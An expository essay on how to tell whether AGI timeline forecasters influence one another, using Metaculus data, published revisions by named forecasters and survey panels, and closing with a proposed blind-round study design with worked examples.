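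Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Frictions in Forecasting*, planned an experiment that would ask 120 to 150 forecasters from ZEW's panel about German economic growth in November 2025. Everyone would see their own previous forecast and the consensus. A randomly chosen half would also learn what share of the others had given a lower forecast than theirs.

Suppose a forecaster predicted 0.4% when the consensus was 0.2%. She might be one of many optimists, or she might be higher than 95% of her colleagues. If she already knows the consensus and cares only about accuracy, learning her rank should change her forecast little. If she moves towards the others after learning that she is an outlier, she probably dislikes standing out, and if she moves further away, she may enjoy it. Telling forecasters their rank wouldn't separate these motives perfectly, because rank could still contain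 some information, for example if a few extreme forecasts had distorted the average.

With 60 to 75 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, roughly half a standard deviation. The researchers also invited other experts to predict the results on a page called *Determinants of Professional Forecasting* (2025), which stopped taking predictions in February 2026. The researchers do not appear to have published the results yet.

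### Why an experiment can't explain last week

Even if a future experiment showed that AGI forecasters move towards the dates they see, it would not show that the twenty forecasters moved because of one another. Similarly, a trial can show that a drug can cause a rash without showing that it caused a particular patient's rash. The patient may not have taken the drug, or may have touched poison ivy on the same day.

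Even with an accurate estimate of influence, we couldn't explain the twenty revisions without a record of who had read what. Suppose five of the forecasters watched the recording and moved from 2036 to 2032, while the other fifteen ignored it. Suppose also that each time forecasters look at other people's dates, they close 30% of the gap between those dates and their own, which is roughly what Cohn and Juergens estimated for earnings analysts.

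If the fifteen look at the average of all twenty forecasts, they first see 2035, only a year earlier than their own date, because most people haven't moved. Closing 30% of that gap moves them less than four months. They would have to look and revise about 18 times to reach 2033, so copying alone could hardly explain a three-year move by Friday. But if they look only at the five who moved, the gap starts at four years, and they reach 2033 after four revisions. That could easily happen within a week, especially if they published only their final date.

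The fifteen may also have watched the recording, which might have moved them to 2033 on its own. An experiment run in another week, on other forecasters, would measure the same 30% influence in all these cases. To find out how much seeing other forecasts contributed to this shift, researchers would have had to hide those forecasts from some of the twenty before Monday.

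## What can be said about AGI forecasts after a capability demonstration?

The available evidence on recent shifts in AGI forecasts consists of the arrival dates forecasters published, the reasons they gave for changing them, and the rules about what they could see. No experiment randomly assigned some people not to see the forecasts when these shifts happened.

### The fall of 2022

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. Their combined date for AGI, under a demanding definition, drifted later during 2021 and then became much earlier in 2022. A line fitted to the whole series has the predicted date moving 5.5 years earlier per calendar year, while a line fitted only to the forecasts from 2022 onwards has it moving 16 years earlier per calendar year.

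People discussing the plot on a forum disagreed about when the fall began. One put it in December 2021 and could not see what had caused it. New models such as PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato came out in April and May 2022, too late to explain a fall that began in December. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to identify the month, because some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021. That commenter also suggested that the cause might be chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning and was starting to attract attention around then.

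A model release can't cause a shift that started before it. But whether the fall began in December or May, forecasters could have been responding to other research news or to one another.

The combined forecast doesn't show who moved, either. Metaculus calculates it as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so it can change when people join or leave. In an example from the site's help page, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and Bailey withdraws after the third. The community forecast falls from 70% to 50%, although nobody has changed a forecast. Newcomers who had always expected AGI early could have caused part of the fall in 2022 in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual users who forecast both before and after that fall.

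### An update after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. That month, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt moved his forecasts later. At the start of the year, he had thought there was about a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, but he lowered this to about 15%. For the start of 2033, he lowered his estimate from about 50% to 45%.

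Greenblatt's main evidence came from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete with a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Greenblatt calculated that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up, but he had thought an even larger jump was plausible.

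Greenblatt used the release of GPT-5 as an occasion to write up the year's changes, and the title and date of his update make it look like a reaction to that model. When a reader asked whether he was making too much of one model, he replied, in a comment published by Redwood Research (2025), that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5". If other forecasters also use releases this way, many updates could appear in the week after a release even though each forecaster had changed their mind gradually over several months. Another commenter said that GPT-5 had lengthened many people's timelines, but gave no count.

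Part of Greenblatt's shift may also have come from time passing without full automation, which lowers the probability that it will happen by a fixed deadline. If he had thought automation equally likely to arrive at any time, the months up to August would have lowered his 25% to about 22% and his 50% to about 47%. The real effect was probably smaller, because he is unlikely to have expected full automation in early 2025. The passage of time affects everyone who forecasts for the same deadline, so their probabilities can fall together without any copying.

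Some evidence suggests that Greenblatt did not simply adopt other people's views. He listed his main disagreements with Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster who expected faster progress. Greenblatt put the chance of a sharp acceleration before AI could reliably do month-long tasks at 10% to 15%, and thought Kokotajlo would say about 35%. He evidently knew Kokotajlo's position well and disagreed with it on this point, though he may have learned from Kokotajlo on others.

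### Two forecasters who publish together

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They updated again on 16 August.

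| Median date for an Automated Coder | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts by about a year and a half after seeing the same news. METR had released a new version of its time horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend, and new models had continued that trend. Both forecasters had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland lowered his to 4.5.

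The forecasters could easily have influenced each other, since they work together, analyzed the data together and published in the same post. Their updating on the same day is not evidence of this either way, because they had planned to publish joint updates every quarter.

The revision test gives little evidence about herding here. Kokotajlo's forecast started about a year earlier than their average and Lifland's about a year later, and the gap between them barely changed. The slope b is about −0.1, which can't be distinguished from zero when the dates are as vague as "late 2029". So there is little sign that the two converged. But Lifland could have copied the size of Kokotajlo's revision, which would have left the gap unchanged, and the test would not detect that.

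The similar totals also had partly different causes. Kokotajlo had previously thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, but he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months if each doubling takes four months. Kokotajlo and colleagues report no such change for Lifland, whose date moved at least as far, so if Lifland was copying Kokotajlo, he wasn't copying all of his reasoning.

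They also used the same forecasting model. When two people put the same new measurements into the same model, their dates will probably shift by similar amounts, even if they never speak. A mistake in the model would affect both forecasts.

By their own account, Kokotajlo and colleagues shifted their forecasts in April partly because some researchers they respected at AI companies still expected automated AI research even sooner than they did. They gave this a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it. Learning from others in this way is sensible, because company researchers may have seen systems that outsiders have not.

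### Deference in the other direction

The August update gives a clearer example of influence, whose size can be estimated. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was now 2 and would have to reach 20 for an Automated Coder. In their simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially, and its rise from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings.

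Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used 5 months, which he said was partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer. The Automated Coder arrives in May 2028 with a doubling time of 5 months, and in November 2027 with 3.5 months. If deference explains the whole difference, it moved this estimate about six months later.

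But Kokotajlo's overall date, which combined this method with two others, moved earlier. His colleagues' influence therefore made his date later than it would otherwise have been, even though his forecast shifted in the same direction as theirs. Someone who saw only that all the dates had moved earlier might have guessed that the forecasters were influencing one another to choose earlier dates.

Lifland and colleagues also clarified that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documentation implied that they allowed for other delays, such as government intervention, although some of them had not. Anyone who stopped allowing for such delays would have moved their date earlier without changing their mind about AI.

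### What stated reasons can prove

Forecasters' explanations are good evidence of what they had seen. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, clearly knew about METR's new measurements and company researchers' views. When a forecaster volunteers that he deferred to someone, there is little reason to doubt him, because he would usually look more expert if he had reached the number alone.

An explanation that mentions no other forecasters is much weaker evidence that those forecasters had no influence. If Lifland had changed his forecast only because Kokotajlo did, he would still have needed to give readers a reason, and METR's data would have been the obvious one. He might even have believed that reason, because a colleague's forecast can make the same data seem more convincing. This could happen with any forecaster, and there is no particular evidence that it happened here.

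The AI Futures Project's model is public, which makes some of the project's explanations easier to check. Anyone can restore an old input and see how much changing it shifted the date, but this doesn't show why the forecaster chose the new value. For instance, the model can show how much Lifland's date depends on a doubling time of 4.5 months, but not whether he would have chosen 4.5 without talking to Kokotajlo.

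A record of what each person thought before the discussion would be more useful. In August, the three forecasters tried to choose their inputs without looking at the resulting dates, to avoid confirming their existing views. They disclosed that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs for it. They could limit their influence on one another in a similar way, by each writing down a date before comparing notes.

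### Tests that need outcomes

Neither S nor Gemmi and Valchev's regression can be applied to AGI dates until AGI arrives. Even then, some questions would be hard to use. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. If this happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

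The outcome of this question is therefore the panel's own opinion. If panelists influence one another, that influence could affect both the forecasts and the outcome. An error-based test would then compare two products of the same influence.

Questions about the near future are more useful. The same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked respondents to predict the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Because a record can only rise, at least half of the public's forecasts were already too low.

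To test for herding, researchers would need many such questions on different subjects. The panel answers five or six questions a month, and some resolve within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers another survey round that included questions on technology company valuations and hiring. About 400 independent forecasts would be enough to distinguish an S of 0.55 from 0.5. But answers to the same question are not independent, so a few questions with hundreds of respondents each would not be enough.

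Such a test would show how people forecast when they expect someone to check their answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, explain that the panel pays for accuracy under rules that give honest forecasts the best expected score. They also note that large prizes for the top forecasters could encourage extreme answers. People who publish AGI dates on blogs face different incentives, so a panelist with an S of 0.5 on short-term questions might still publish an AGI date that differs from what she believes.

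For questions with no available outcome, the panel may score members partly by comparing their answers with other members' answers. Some ways of doing this are meant to reward honesty, but they could also give members a reason to think about what everyone else will say, and researchers would have to allow for that.

### Forecasting with the consensus on the screen

The revision test doesn't require known outcomes, but on a public platform it has a problem besides noise, because forecasters may be able to see the community forecast. Under its rules as of October 2025, Metaculus hides that forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't influence later ones too much. After that, users can see it unless they choose to hide it in their settings. Questions about AGI stay open for years, so most forecasts on them come after the hidden period.

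Suppose the community date for AGI is 2036 on Monday morning, when a demonstration takes place, and 2034 by Wednesday. On Thursday, a user who had said 2036 watches the recording and changes her date to 2034. She may have copied the community date, or she may have reached the same conclusion as the people who watched earlier. Comparing her forecast with the lagged consensus would not show which happened, because the number she might have copied is only minutes old. Comparing her with users who hide the community forecast would not show it either, because people who prefer to forecast alone may differ in other ways.

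Metaculus users also have an incentive to copy. Metaculus staff have acknowledged that someone who always matched the community forecast would earn a high accuracy score, and that temporarily hiding the community forecast only partly prevents this.

But researchers could also use hidden periods to compare how much users revise their forecasts just before and just after the community forecast appears. Users make the earlier forecasts without seeing that number. Some Metaculus tournaments have used longer hidden periods, which would provide more of these forecasts. AI questions that open soon after a major release would be the most useful.

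For AGI forecasts, even more than for earnings forecasts, the order of publication is poor evidence of who changed their mind first. Greenblatt waited for GPT-5 before writing up months of evidence, and Lifland and colleagues published their second-quarter update in August because they had been busy with other projects.

### What panel members can see

Surveys avoid some of these problems. Murphy and colleagues describe a form that gives panelists background information, historical data and the rules for resolving each question. They do not mention it showing other people's answers. Panelists can compare their forecasts with others' once the results are out. They therefore probably answer without seeing other panelists' forecasts from the current round, but they may know the results of earlier rounds and can read AGI forecasts elsewhere.

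In April and May 2026, the panel repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. On the answer scale, 8 means an effect comparable to that of electricity and 9 to that of agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The gap between the two groups fell by about half. The superforecasters might have learned from the experts' published answers, or both groups might have responded to the same nine months of AI progress. The average forecast changed only slightly, but many people moved more than that, some up and some down, unlike the twenty forecasters who all moved the same way. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one point, and the rest stayed within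 a point of their earlier answer.

METR's Mythos result came out three days before that survey closed, which created a rough natural experiment, since only panelists who answered from 8 May onward could have used the result. If the survey platform recorded when each panelist answered, researchers could compare the earlier and later forecasts of METR's record, though people who answer late may differ from those who answer early. Panelists can also edit their answers for a short time, and the published analysis uses only the final version, so researchers would need the earlier versions too.

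### A design that could work

Most parts of a better study already exist. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts give estimates over several rounds, with a controlled exchange of information between rounds. It uses the average of the final round as the group's judgment, but researchers would also need to keep the first round to measure influence. Hadshar describes a longer study, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which 169 forecasters went through four stages over four months and had incentives to be accurate and to write persuasive explanations.

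A study of AGI forecasts could work as follows:

1. Before a major release, everyone gives a date for the same precisely defined milestone, and the researchers record the time.
2. Everyone also gives the date they would forecast after each of several possible results, for example if the new system finishes a month-long project without help or if it fails.
3. As soon as the result is out, everyone studies it and gives a new date without seeing anyone else's.
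4. The researchers show everyone's new dates to a randomly chosen half, and then ask both halves to forecast again.
5. At each stage, forecasters list what they have read and whom they have talked to about the result.

The conditional forecasts in the second step have a small precedent. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, given several hypothetical test results.

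The half that doesn't see other forecasts is needed because people may change their dates between the third and fourth steps for other reasons, such as correcting a slip, thinking about the result for longer or hearing more news.

### Splitting a shift into two parts

Suppose ten forecasters take part, and the researchers show the new dates to five of them. Here are those five forecasters' dates:

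| | Before the event | Blind forecast | After seeing others' dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2030 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Paul | 2033 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Rosa | 2036 | 2034 | 2032 |
| Kofi | 2039 | 2038 | 2035 |
| Dana | 2042 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Average | 2036 | 2034 | 2033 |

The first group's average moved three years earlier, from 2036 to 2033, and two of those years came in the blind round, before anyone had seen anyone else's new date. The other five forecasters also averaged 2036 before the event and 2034 in the blind round. When they forecast again without seeing other people's dates, their average was 2033.8. So 0.2 years of the first group's final one-year move probably came from later news or second thoughts, and the remaining 0.8 years came from seeing other people's dates.

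The result depends on how the researchers define the consensus. The first group's median went from 2036 to 2034 and then to 2032, so half of its shift came after the dates were visible, compared with a third of the shift in the average.

Forecasters can also influence one another without changing the average. If all five had moved halfway from their blind forecasts to the group's average of 2034, they would have ended at 2031, 2032, 2034, 2036 and 2037. Four of the five would have changed their dates because of the others, but the average would still be 2034. Researchers should also measure how far each person moves towards the dates she sees, and compare that with how far people move towards those dates without seeing them.

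The conditional forecasts provide a check on the blind round. Suppose the ten forecasters had said beforehand that if the system finished the project, they would move to 2034.5 on average, a shift of 1.5 years, but in the blind round they moved by 2 years. The result may have been more impressive than the description, or they may have misjudged how they would react. They may also have read other people's reactions before giving their blind forecasts, and the reading records could help check this.

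With ten people, an effect of 0.8 years could easily be chance. If individual changes between the last two rounds have a standard deviation of two years, each group would need about 100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is large enough. Repeating the study after several releases would allow smaller groups.

This design wouldn't show whether people moved towards the others to learn from them or to avoid standing out. To separate these motives, researchers could randomly choose half of the people who see the dates, tell them their final forecasts will appear under their names, and promise the rest anonymity. If the named forecasters move further towards the group, concern for their reputation is a likely reason.

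The blind round is the hardest part to do well, because forecasters often see the first reactions to a major release within minutes. A forecaster who has read a famous colleague's new date may be following it in her "blind" forecast, and researchers would count that influence as a response to the news. If the company agreed, researchers could reduce this problem by showing participants the result before it becomes public and collecting their forecasts immediately.
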